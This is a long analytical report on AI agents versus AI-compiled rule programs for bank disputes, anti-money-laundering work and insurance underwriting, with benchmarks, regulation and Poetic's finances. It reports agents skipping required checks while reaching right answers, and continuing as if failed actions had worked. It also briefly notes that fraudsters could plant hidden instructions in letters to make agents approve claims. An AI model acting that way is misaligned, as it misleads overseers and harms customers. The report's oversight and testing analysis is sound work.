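Agents have improved very fast. In June 2025, Amazon's *SOP-Bench* reported that two common types of agent resolved 27% and 48% of its cases on average. About a year later, the best model in Schabert and Peters' test resolved 86% of cases from an updated version while also following the procedure, though clearer instructions probably account for part of the gain. In spring 2026, AIG's Peter Zaffino told investors that agents could work alone for less than an hour when the insurer started with Anthropic's Claude 2.0, and could now work alone for up to 30 hours (Musselwhite, 2026, *AI advancing faster than expected as AIG builds multi-agentic solution*).

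An agent can also handle cases that programmers didn't foresee. One example is the gym whose charges began to appear under its parent company's name, which led the dispute program to block a regular customer's card. An agent looking at the same history would see a $60 monthly charge from a company that owns gyms, and would probably connect it to the customer's gym. Programmers can add a rule for this later, but by then some customers have lost the use of their cards.

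A bank would also have to keep rewriting its rules, as XCON's maintainers did, and with fifty compiled procedures it would have fifty sets to keep current. An agent's instructions need updating too, but a new model can improve the agent's decisions without any change to the instructions. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that AI researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, and that general methods using more computing power had then overtaken them. His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition, but expert systems also fit the pattern well. On this view, Poetic's 3,000 rules are a temporary fix that better models will soon make unnecessary.

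Better models would also help Poetic, because they would write better programs and make fewer mistakes when repairing them. No model can work out that the real threshold is $1 million if the manual gives $10,000 and nobody has corrected it. The argument for agents is therefore weaker the more a task's difficulty lies in knowing the bank's own habits rather than in reasoning about the case.

### How small errors add up

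Improvising matters most in long tasks, because each step is another chance to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A fraud investigation of 40 steps, each 99% reliable, therefore succeeds only about 67% of the time. For 99% of investigations to succeed, each step has to be about 99.975% reliable, or roughly one mistake in 4,000 steps.

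| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 82% |
| 99.975% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

Real work rarely fits this formula, partly because an agent can notice a mistake and go back. If it opens the wrong customer's file, the name won't match the alert, and it can search again. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches 90% of those mistakes before they do harm. Then only 0.1% of steps fail, and 96% of the 40-step investigations come out right.

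Mistakes also cluster in hard cases. One blurred scan can cause mistakes in ten steps of an investigation, while the next hundred investigations have none. If the same number of mistakes falls on fewer cases, more cases come out entirely right. But an agent is less likely to correct a mistake caused by a blurred scan, since it may well misread the scan again.

A compiled program doesn't make random errors, but if one of its rules is wrong, it repeats the mistake in every case the rule covers, and running it again doesn't help. A bank could reduce an agent's random errors by running each case three times and taking the majority decision. If each run were independent and right 90% of the time, the majority would be right 97.2% of the time.

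### The same task twenty times

Whether a majority vote would work depends on how random an agent's mistakes are. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, a study from Microsoft and several universities, provide the best evidence. They wrote 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, a consulting firm's IT and personnel support, and the internal IT desk of an online bank. In each task an agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, follows the company's policy and changes records in mock databases. A run succeeds only if all the required changes are right and the agent has changed nothing else. The researchers ran 18 models 20 times on every task. These are four of the results:

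| Model | Success in a single run | Tasks completed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 completed almost half of the 507 tasks 20 times in a row. If its runs had been independent, it would probably not have done so on any task. On the other tasks, it succeeded only 36% of the time on average. GPT-6 Astra's results were even more clearly split, with an average of about 21% on the tasks it didn't always complete. Kimi-K3 had nearly the same single-run score as GPT-6 Astra but was far less consistent.

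So the strongest models improvise less than Wagner suggests, at least in the sense that they tend to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time. This is useful to a bank, which could find the kinds of dispute an agent always handles correctly and give it only those. It also makes the majority vote less useful, because voting can't correct a task that the agent usually gets wrong. And a model that failed at least once in 20 runs on more than half the tasks is still far less reliable than a bank needs.

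Trouble with tools accounted for 96% of Claude Opus 5's failures. The agent didn't recover when a search found nothing or a system rejected a request, and sometimes it continued as if the action had worked. A well-written program would check for these problems at every step.

These scores are much better than those from 2024, when GPT-4o completed 61% of a set of retail tasks in a single run but only 25% in eight runs in a row, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). But newer models haven't always scored higher. In Li and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 65% in a single run, GPT-5.6 got 62% and the newer GPT-6 Astra got 58%. A bank can't assume that an upgrade will help, so it has to test its agent again whenever the supplier replaces the model.

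The scores also depend heavily on the test. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of 555 tasks in customer-record software, Claude Opus 5 completed about 83% in the first round and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 84%. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites earlier results of around 25% for leading models on a banking test that doesn't give the agent the bank's policy at the outset. Even with the key documents in the instructions, the best models reached only about 40%. Missing knowledge was therefore a large part of the problem, as Wagner would expect, but not all of it.

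### Right answers without the checks

For know-your-customer work, a bank needs to know both whether the agent did the checks and whether it got the right answer. Schabert and Peters, who work at Amazon Web Services and a German university, measured both in 15,475 trials on 13 kinds of work from *SOP-Bench*. They gave the procedure to four models that anyone can download, in two ways. In one, the agent had the whole text from the start. In the other, a server released each step only after the agent had reported a result for the previous one.

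| Model | Followed the procedure: whole text | Followed it: one step at a time | Followed it and got the right answer: whole text | Followed it and got the right answer: one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B (small) | 76% | 95% | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 78.6% | 79.0% |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 84.8% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 85.5% | 83.8% |

The most worrying result came from checks on business customers, where agents given the whole procedure at once skipped prescribed checks in 31–49% of the cases they got right. They apparently inferred the answer from the information they already had. A bank that looked only at accuracy would have counted all of these cases as successes. When the server released one step at a time, the share of correct cases with skipped checks fell to 0–8%.

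The researchers counted a run as having "followed the procedure" if it used at least half of the expected tools. When they required every tool, GLM 5 scored 87% and Kimi K2.5 scored 89%, and releasing one step at a time lowered those scores to 84% and 83%. These stricter figures are uncertain because the test data don't list exactly which tools each case needs, but they suggest that code has a real advantage in following procedures. *MANTRA* (2026), which ran six models five times on 285 tasks, also found that none reached very high compliance with procedures. The weaker models often changed a record before looking anything up.

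The step-by-step server also made agents worse at procedures that branch, because they couldn't see later steps. Scores fell by an average of 14 percentage points on one referral-fraud procedure and by 22 on sorting videos. A compiled program avoids this problem because its code already contains the branches. Schabert and Peters also point out that a badly written procedure leads to "consistent but wrong execution", a weakness that compiled programs share.

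Their work also casts doubt on an earlier result from Xu and colleagues. They left out warehouse inspection because a bug in the benchmark's barcode tool made the correct procedure give the wrong answer in 41% of cases, and agents that avoided the tool scored higher. Xu's team took most of its procedures from the same benchmark, so the bug may explain why one of its models did much better in warehouse inspection with the plain text than with the compiled workflow.

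### Underwriting and financial research

*Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest public test to AIG's work, though the test is already dated. Researchers at Snorkel AI built it with the help of professional underwriters. It has 300 tasks, such as deciding whether an applicant fits the insurer's guidelines or what limit to put on a policy. Of 13 models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with about 90% of answers correct. Scores dropped by up to 20% when models had to succeed in repeated runs. When asked to recommend insurance products, two small OpenAI models invented ones that weren't in the guidelines 58–66% of the time.

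More recent scores for financial research come from Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*. On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 69.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.9%. The leading model cost $4.83 per task, far more than the 50 cents a case in the worked month. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

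These results show the limits of current agents, but they don't show that Poetic's programs would do better. An analyst who researches a company follows no fixed procedure, so there is little to compile, and a program like Poetic's couldn't attempt most of these tasks. Nobody has published a test that gives such a program and a current agent the same bank cases and instructions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sensibly recommends that anyone who runs one repeat the runs, set the minimum acceptable results beforehand, and report each measure separately instead of merging them into one score.

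### AIG uses both

AIG is a Poetic customer but is also building a system of agents with Palantir and Anthropic. AIG began with a tool now called AIG Assist, which uses language models to read brokers' submissions. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at AIG* describes how the tool extracts the data, compares each submission with the kinds of risk AIG wants, and puts the most promising ones at the top of the underwriter's queue with a summary. AIG first used the tool for insurance for private companies and non-profits. By early 2026 it had extended the tool to seven more lines of insurance, according to Coverager's *AIG AI*.

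The need was greatest at Lexington, AIG's business for risks that standard insurers avoid. In 2024 Lexington received about 300,000 new submissions and sold about 6,700 policies, or roughly 2%, so underwriters who read every submission would have spent most of their time on ones that didn't lead to a sale. In an early deployment of AIG Assist, the time to process a submission fell from three or four weeks to less than a day. Lexington received more than 370,000 submissions in 2025, and Zaffino said AIG could process far more without additional staff, according to the trade publication Carrier Management.

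Zaffino later said that, for mid-sized property customers, Lexington produced 30% more quotes, took 55% less time to produce each one, and sold about 40% more policies. By those figures, the share of quotes that led to a sale rose by only about 8%. Most of the extra sales therefore came from quoting more business, as one would expect from a tool that saves reading time.

All these figures come from AIG, and Emerj notes that the company hasn't given enough detail to separate the tool's effect from other changes. At least one other change was large. Eric Andersen, chief executive since June 2026, said that AIG had shifted Lexington towards mid-sized and smaller customers and away from large accounts, where competition was fiercest (Hemenway (2026), in *AIG Steps Back from NPW Growth Target on Pressure in Some Lines*). Sales to mid-sized customers might therefore have grown without AIG Assist.

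AIG also said that the accuracy of data extraction rose from about 75% to more than 90%. That is still far too low for issuing a policy unchecked. At 90%, extracting the 400 facts in the broker's submission about forty warehouses would produce 40 errors. But it may be good enough for deciding which submissions to read first, especially if an underwriter checks the important facts before making an offer. Wagner's remark that 80% accuracy is "0% usable" applies to a system that makes the final decision, not to one that prepares work for someone else. The errors most likely to go unnoticed are those that put good submissions at the bottom of the queue, where nobody opens them.

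The next stage gives more of the analysis to agents. Under the plan Zaffino set out in spring 2026, one agent would read the submission, another would assess the risk against AIG's guidelines, and another would compare the price with the company's targets. A "collaboration agent" would combine their findings for the underwriter. Palantir's software supplies what AIG calls an ontology, a digital map of its processes and data that the agents can consult. AIG was testing such systems at the time and has published no results.

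Underwriters keep the decisions on risk, price and coverage. AIG says it will be able to monitor each agent and step in at any moment, and that human oversight will remain essential (Musselwhite). Zaffino also described the agents as companions that can challenge an underwriter's decision.

Errors still accumulate when the work is split among agents. If four agents in a chain were each right 97% of the time, independently, the whole chain would be right about 89% of the time. In practice, the errors would often be connected. If the reading agent recorded a wooden building as concrete, the risk agent could use that record to conclude that the building is safe, and the pricing agent could use it to conclude that the price is fair. The underwriter would then see several findings that agree and have less reason to check the original document.

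AIG and Poetic haven't said how their shared process relates to any of this. It may be a back-office job that doesn't involve an underwriter's judgement, in which case the two systems don't compete. Zaffino praised both systems and is now moving to Palantir, one of the suppliers. He left AIG's board in September and will start in January 2027 as global head of financial services, while continuing to advise AIG, according to Hemenway (2026), in *AIG Executive Chair and Former CEO Zaffino Set to Exit for Palantir*.

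### Designs that mix the two

A company can combine fixed code with an AI agent. Salesforce, which sells software for sales and customer service, has added a scripting language to its agents. It says that an agent with carefully tuned instructions follows them about 95% of the time, and that most companies can't accept a 5% failure rate in a job like order returns. With the scripting language, customers can write fixed logic for the steps that must always happen the same way and leave the rest to the model. In a card dispute, for example, the agent could talk freely with the cardholder, while the script made sure it added up the week's charges before offering a refund.

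Pega, which sells software for handling disputes, promotes "Predictable AI Agents". In The Agile Brand's 2025 podcast *Autonomous innovation using predictable AI agents with Peter van der Putten, Pega*, the host presents them as a governed alternative to "freewheeling" prompt-based AI, able to act on their own while still following the company's business rules.

Both companies start with an agent and restrict it, whereas Poetic starts with the procedure and turns as much of it as possible into code. Salesforce lets the customer choose which steps are fixed. Poetic hasn't said whether its customers can make that choice or the system makes it for them, which matters for a step such as deciding whether a misspelt address is an innocent mistake.

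The server that Schabert and Peters built combines fixed programs and agents in a third way. It fixes the order of the steps, has a model carry out each one, and records every result. In one customer-service procedure, those records showed that two steps were in the wrong order for some cases, and an AI tool corrected the order in under a minute. But running the procedure step by step cost two to three times as much as giving the agent the whole text, because the model works at every step. Poetic's approach should be much cheaper once the program exists.

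### Which tasks suit which design

Whether a program is worth building depends on how many cases it handles and how often the procedure changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program saves a bank $1.50 a case compared with an agent, counting both tokens and the time people spend checking the agent's work. The program costs $120,000 to build and $15,000 a month more than the agent to maintain. At 10,000 cases a month, the savings only cover the extra maintenance. At 20,000, the bank comes out $15,000 a month ahead and recovers the building cost in eight months. If new products or rules force the bank to rebuild the program every six months, it never recovers that cost.

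Variety matters because each extra rule tends to cover fewer cases than the last. Fifty rules might handle 90% of card disputes, and the next two hundred only another 8%. At some point it makes more sense to send the unusual cases to an agent or a specialist. A bank can also start with an agent and turn the common cases into a program once it has seen enough of them, as Microsoft does with faults in its network. Card disputes and routine fraud alerts seem well suited to a program, with a model to read the letters. Brokers' submissions vary much more, so an agent that prepares the file for an underwriter seems better for most of that work.

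Neither design is better in every case, because some errors do more harm than others. An agent's occasional mistakes matter little when the consequences are minor and somebody will notice them, as when AIG Assist sorts a queue. When a mistake could lock a customer out of her money, a program is easier to test in advance, and the bank can find everyone affected by a wrong rule. For a rare decision with a lot of money at stake, such as insuring the forty warehouses, a person should probably decide, whichever system prepares the file.

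Fraud is also difficult because thieves adapt to the system they face. They can stay below a program's thresholds, or send an agent a letter with hidden instructions to approve a claim. If a model only chooses one of four labels for that letter, the worst it can do is choose the wrong one, and the program's other checks still apply. But an agent that can unlock accounts might be tricked into unlocking one.

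## What regulators require of automated decisions

When Poetic announced its funding, The Next Web asked whether the company's accuracy claims would satisfy a regulator or an auditor. No federal law sets a single standard for automated decisions in American finance. A bank or insurer must show different things in different kinds of cases, but its duties are the same whether a clerk, an agent or a fixed program makes the decision.

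### Disputed payments

Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Both are separate from the card networks' chargeback rules, so a bank that loses a chargeback may still owe its customer a refund.

| | Debit card (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's deadline | 60 days after the bank sends the statement | 60 days after the statement, in writing |
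| Bank's first deadline | Decide in 10 business days or give provisional credit | Acknowledge the dispute in 30 days |
| Bank's final deadline | 45 days, or 90 for purchases from merchants | Two billing cycles, and at most 90 days |
| Disputed money meanwhile | Customer can spend the provisional credit | Customer can withhold payment |
| If the bank rejects the claim | Written explanation, and documents on request | Written explanation, and documents on request |

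If the man with four $20 charges from an online shop used a debit card and phoned the bank on Monday 13 July 2026, the bank's time limit would run from that call. The bank can ask him to confirm the dispute in writing, and it can withhold the provisional credit if he doesn't, but it still has to investigate. A program that starts counting when a form arrives could be late in every case that begins with a phone call.

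The bank has until Monday 27 July to decide. If it needs longer, it must credit the $80 by then, tell him within two business days and let him spend the money. It then has until 11 October to finish.

Suppose the shop sends proof of delivery, and on Friday 21 August the bank concludes that the customer placed the orders himself. By Wednesday 26 August it must send him a written explanation of its findings and tell him he can ask for the documents it relied on. If it takes back the $80, it must tell him the date and amount. For the next five business days it must keep paying any cheques and regular bills that the $80 would have covered. If the bank had found fraud, it would have had one business day to correct the error.

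Code is very good at this part of the job because it can count business days and send every required letter in every case. But the law also puts the burden on the bank to show that the customer authorised a payment. The dispute program from the earlier example declines larger claims just because the cardholder has used the merchant before, and buying from an online marketplace in May doesn't prove that the cardholder placed an order there in July. A bank that relied on this rule alone would probably break the law in the same way every time.

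In July 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Bank of America a total of $225 million over its handling of prepaid cards for unemployment benefits. The bureau found that the bank had replaced reasonable investigations with an automated filter, a simple set of flags that led it to reject fraud claims and freeze accounts. The bank was fined even though the filter was consistent.

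The type of claim also determines the customer's rights. The woman who moved $2,000 to a "safe account" on a caller's advice made the payment herself, so it generally isn't unauthorised under Regulation E. If the caller had tricked her into reading out a security code and then made the transfer himself, it would be unauthorised, and the bank would usually have to refund most or all of it. She might write "I was tricked" in either case, so a program that uses a language model to sort such letters needs a category for each and a way to ask her which one applies.

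### Money-laundering alerts and customer checks

The rules on money laundering leave more to judgement. A bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve laundering or an attempt to avoid the reporting rules. It has 30 days to report after it detects the facts behind the suspicion, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. This period doesn't necessarily start with an alert, since the bank may first need to check whether the activity is suspicious, but examiners expect a prompt review.

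A bank doesn't have to report the dry cleaner just for depositing about $9,000 in cash several times a week. It needs some reason to suspect that the owner is avoiding the $10,000 limit, as FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives these reports, and the banking agencies clarified in October 2025. A rule that reports every customer with this pattern would be easy to write, but it wouldn't check for that reason.

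The opposite rule, which is also easy to write, would close the alert if the deposits matched the turnover the owner declared when he opened the account. A launderer who declared a high turnover at that point would pass every month.

The same guidance confirmed that banks don't have to document a decision not to file. Most will probably keep documenting these decisions anyway, and a program can record the reasons with almost no extra work. If a bank does file, it must keep the supporting documents for five years.

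A bank must also have an anti-money-laundering programme, with internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training and independent testing. Its own staff can do the testing if they are independent of the work they test. Poetic's engineers could hardly count as independent testers of software they had built, and neither could the experts whose corrections went into it.

Fixed code makes the tester's job easier because she can read the rule that closed 4,000 alerts instead of reconstructing what forty investigators were thinking. She still needs to investigate a sample of those alerts from scratch, since following the procedure doesn't by itself show that the decisions were right.

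These requirements may change soon. The agencies proposed a new programme rule in April 2026, and OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no final version. The Federal Reserve's matching proposal, made in July, would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's newsletter *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). That could help a bank whose investigators sometimes skip a step. It would do less for a bank with a wrong rule in its software, because the error would affect every matching case and so would probably count as systemic.

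The know-your-customer rules are changing too. When a business opens an account, the bank has to identify anyone who owns at least a quarter of it and one person who controls it. FinCEN has already lifted the requirement to repeat this each time the business opens another account. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency proposed making that relief permanent. The proposal would also specify what information banks must collect about each owner. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) links the changes to how often banks collect the information and to immigration status.

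A program that repeated the owner check for every new account would now do unnecessary work, though it wouldn't break the rule. If the proposal becomes final, someone at the bank will have to make sure the program includes the new questions by a fixed date.

### Whether the program is a "model"

Banks use statistical models to price loans, estimate losses and score payments for fraud. From 2011, federal guidance set out how they should test and oversee these models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering work.

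The consultancy Protiviti (2026) says the old definition of a model covered quantitative methods that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. The new definition requires the method to be complex and drops the word "mathematical", according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). It also excludes simple arithmetic and "deterministic rule-based processes and software" that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use.

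Rule-based code written by AI probably doesn't count as a model, because the definition depends on what the software does and the theory behind it, not on who wrote it. For example, code that adds up a week of disputed charges and compares the total with $25 does arithmetic and then applies a rule.

The answer is less clear if the $25 came from a statistical study of which limit would cost the bank least. The design would then be based on statistical theory, so the exclusion might not apply. But the program's output would still be "refund" or "decline", which is hardly a quantitative estimate. The program might also use the risk score from the bank's monitoring software. That score very likely comes from a model, and the bank would have to consider whether the program uses the score for its intended purpose.

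A footnote in the main federal guidance on models excludes generative AI (which produces text, images or code) and agents because they are new and changing quickly. That exclusion applies to both the language model that reads the customer's letter and the AI that writes and repairs Poetic's programs. Other parts of the system may be too simple for the guidance to cover, so almost the whole system could fall outside it.

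The exclusion has limited effect because the guidance isn't binding even on the systems it covers. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which include SoFi. Regulators can still act against a bank for breaking the law or for unsafe practices. The footnote leaves banks to work out suitable controls for whatever the guidance excludes.

A sensible bank would probably use the guidance's methods anyway. One is "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the project and have enough standing to force a change. Another is outcomes analysis, which compares a program's output with what later happened, such as whether a thief emptied an account after the program unlocked it. The agencies also recommend that banks document and justify any customisation of suppliers' products. For Poetic's software, that could mean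 documenting nearly everything, since each program is built around one customer's rules.

The agencies also plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's list of bulletins up to 2 December includes no such request.

### What examiners look at instead

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for AI, which it now calls "super intelligence", following an executive order. The framework sets no new requirements for banks, but it shows what an examiner may ask about. It applies mainly to generative AI and agents.

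OCC (2026) suggests judging a system's risk by the consequences of a failure, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it, more than by its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By that standard, a program that refunds money and unlocks accounts deserves close attention even if its code is simple.

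The framework is an even better fit for the AI that repairs the program. An examiner could ask what that AI may change, whether it can deploy new code on its own, and who can stop it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains the difference between a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, and a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. A bank might reasonably let the AI adjust to a renamed button while a person watches, but require a person's approval before it changes the refund limit.

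State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September 2026 their umbrella group published similar material, a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### Responsibility for the supplier's mistakes

A bank can't pass its legal duties to Poetic. WBK Industry News' *Agencies Issue Risk Management Guidance for Third-Party Relationships* summarises federal guidance from 2023, under which using an outside supplier doesn't diminish the bank's responsibility to operate safely and follow the law. If a program misses the ten-day deadline, the bank is responsible. The bank may be able to recover its losses from Poetic under their contract, but the customer doesn't have to wait for it to do so.

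Chime has offered its accounts through partner banks, so those banks may have to oversee Chime, its use of Poetic, and any AI company whose models Poetic uses.

In September 2026 the agencies proposed replacing the 2023 guidance with a less detailed version. The 2023 guidance still applies for now, and Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) gives 16 December as the new deadline for comments. Under the proposal, a bank could decide that other factors make up for a supplier's short history, its refusal of on-site visits or its unwillingness to share some information, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

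This would make it easier for a bank to hire a young company that discloses little. But the proposal still treats a relationship as higher risk if a disruption could lead to more than a trivial breach of the law. A failure that stopped a bank from deciding disputes on time would probably qualify. The bank therefore needs a fallback, such as enough trained staff to decide the disputes themselves. That would reduce the savings, particularly if the bank had already laid those staff off.

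### Insurance

American states regulate insurance, mostly without federal involvement. Their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and by 2025 about half the states had issued some version of it. Under the bulletin, insurers that use AI in regulated work should have a written programme covering governance, testing, data and outside suppliers. A regulator can ask to see the programme and the supplier contracts. The bulletin also recommends that those contracts give the insurer the right to audit the supplier and require the supplier to cooperate with regulators.

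The bulletin reminds insurers that existing law forbids decisions that are inaccurate, arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory. Fixed code prevents only one kind of arbitrary decision, which is treating identical cases differently, such as accepting a warehouse on Monday and refusing an identical one on Tuesday. Refusing every warehouse built before 1990 is still arbitrary if the cutoff was copied from a manual and nobody can give a reason for it.

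New York has more specific guidance on underwriting and pricing. In a circular letter of July 2024, its Department of Financial Services told insurers to check whether their AI systems, or the outside consumer data they use, discriminate unfairly. The insurer first looks for a disproportionate effect on a protected group. If it finds one, it asks whether there is a legitimate and fair reason for the practice. If there is, it looks for another method that would serve the same purpose with less harm. The insurer should test a system before using it, regularly afterwards, and whenever it materially changes the system.

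An insurer that turns someone down must also give specific reasons, even if a supplier considers its algorithm secret. An insurer that used Poetic for such decisions would therefore need access to the rules, because a log that stated only "declined" would not provide those reasons.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AIG's work with Poetic. The New York letter is mainly about people, while the forty warehouses belong to a business. The letter covers insurers licensed in the state, so it probably doesn't apply to Lexington, which sells insurance outside the ordinary licensing system. And if Poetic's program only copies building values from a spreadsheet, it may not be making an underwriting decision.

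The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness or prices their life or health insurance. The EU has amended the law to delay the duties for these systems, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Fraud detection is exempt from the credit category, and property insurance isn't on the list, so the duties wouldn't apply to most of Poetic's known work even if it operated in Europe. The Act's definition of AI is less favourable to Poetic than the American definition of a model. The preamble excludes software that follows rules "defined solely by natural persons", but Poetic's system may infer some of its rules from past cases.

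### What repeatable code and logs can prove

The benefit is clearest when somebody questions an old decision. Banks must keep evidence of compliance with Regulation E for two years. If an examiner asks in the spring of 2028 about the man's dispute from July 2026, the bank may by then be running version 31 of the program. If it kept version 12, the shop's evidence, and the values recorded at the time, it can show exactly how the program reached its decision, whereas a clerk would be unlikely to remember the case.

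The bank can also use the log to explain its decision to the man, though a rule number alone, as in "Declined under rule 3", doesn't explain it. He needs a finding he can challenge, such as "The shop delivered the goods to your address on 9 July, and you signed for them." The program can fill in such a letter from the log if it was designed to record the facts as well as the rule.

A replay of past cases can also show an examiner which decisions a new rule would have changed.

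A log can be accurate even when the decision it records is wrong. If the shop sends the delivery receipt for another customer with the same surname, the program reads "delivered", declines the claim and records every step correctly. Only someone who opens the receipt will see that the address is wrong, which is one reason the customer's right to ask for the documents matters.

The rule itself may also be unfair. If a KYC program requires the name on an application to match the identity document exactly, it will reject more people with two surnames, or with names that can be spelled several ways in English. Every rejection would follow the procedure, so to notice the pattern, the bank would have to compare rejection rates between groups of customers. It often has no record of which group a customer belongs to. It could estimate this from names and addresses, but that analysis isn't part of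 the program's log.

If an independent tester approves version 12 in June and AI repairs part of it in August, her report no longer describes the program that is deciding cases. If the repair changes a rule, she may need to test again. The OCC framework suggests reassessing an AI system after a material change, much as New York's letter does, so the bank needs to decide in advance which repairs count as material. Its contract should also bar Poetic from releasing those without approval.

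### Poetic's certificates and "zero data retention"

Poetic describes itself as "SOC 2 Type II and PCI DSS certified, HIPAA and GDPR compliant". Its website also shows badges for ISO 27001 and the CCPA, California's privacy law. These claims and badges concern how the company protects data and don't establish that its programs make correct or lawful decisions.

SOC 2 Type II is the most useful to a bank. An independent accountant examines whether a company's controls worked over a period, often six months or a year, and writes a report. The report always covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". Processing integrity covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. It is closest to what a bank would want to know about Poetic, but companies often leave it out. OpenAI, for example, lists the other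 four for its own report. Poetic hasn't said which it chose. A bank can ask for the full report, which also lists any controls that failed and those the customer is expected to run itself.

PCI DSS is the card industry's standard for protecting card numbers, which matters for disputes. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information security. The other three are laws, and a company's statement that it complies with them is weaker evidence than an auditor's report. The US government doesn't certify companies under HIPAA, the health privacy law, and California has no official certificate for the CCPA. European law allows approved GDPR certificates, but Poetic claims compliance without naming one.

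Poetic says on its website that all of a customer's data stays in the customer's environment, and that Poetic "processes data in-transit with zero data retention, including for AI". Together, these statements probably mean that Poetic or an outside AI supplier may process the data, but neither keeps a copy afterwards. That promise is valuable because a supplier can't later leak data it doesn't hold. The bank should check that the AI supplier has agreed to the same terms, since such suppliers often keep prompts for a few weeks to look for misuse unless a customer arranges otherwise.

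The statement also leaves open what happens to the material used in the build stage. The resulting rules and code have to be stored somewhere, and a bank's fraud thresholds would be very useful to a thief, even with customers' names removed. The promise also doesn't cover what engineers see on site, which depends on the access the bank gives them.

Zero retention also leaves all the record-keeping to the bank. If Poetic and the AI supplier keep nothing, the only evidence of how a model read a customer's letter in July 2026 is what the bank stored at the time.

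## The valuation and OpenAI's interest

A bank that hands its disputes to Poetic needs the company to stay in business, and the June funding round is the best public guide to its finances. Investors put in $50 million at a valuation of $500 million. If that valuation includes the new money (a "post-money" valuation), they bought 10% of the company, which was worth $450 million before the round. If it doesn't, they bought about 9%, and the company was worth $550 million after the round.

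Poetic's press release mentions only "a $500M valuation", which could be pre-money or post-money. Zaveri wrote that the company "is now valued at $500 million", which suggests post-money, and Forge Global, the share marketplace, also treats the figure that way. The Royal Gazette has the same wording as Zaveri, so it probably isn't separate evidence. Ten per cent, the post-money answer, is therefore likelier.

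Either figure probably overstates what the whole company would sell for. A start-up's valuation is normally the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares, but the newest shares usually carry extra rights. Venture investors tend to buy preferred shares, which let them take their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. If Poetic's new investors have the standard terms, they could take $50 million from a $100 million sale of the company, despite owning only a tenth of the shares. Poetic hasn't published the terms.

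### Revenue, profit and four employees

Poetic says it reached "an eight-figure run rate in 2025 with just four employees". That is $10 million to $99 million, so the investors paid about 5 to 50 times revenue. Five times would be cheap for a fast-growing software company. At fifty times, the investors would be counting on years of rapid growth.

A run rate can also make a young company's sales look larger than they are. Sales of $833,000 in a single month give a run rate of $10 million. If Poetic's monthly sales rose steadily from nothing in January to that level in December, it took in only about $5 million over the year. One-off fees for building programs would inflate the run rate further. But the investors set their price in 2026, when revenue may already have been much higher.

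Kleiner Perkins, the lead investor, says Poetic "became profitable in 2025", though Poetic's own press release doesn't mention profit. The claim is easy to believe. Four people at $225,000 each, the top of the range Poetic now advertises for engineers, would cost $900,000 a year before benefits. Even the smallest eight-figure run rate, $10 million, would leave more than $9 million for computing, travel and other costs. But "became profitable" could refer to one good quarter, and the count of four may leave out contractors.

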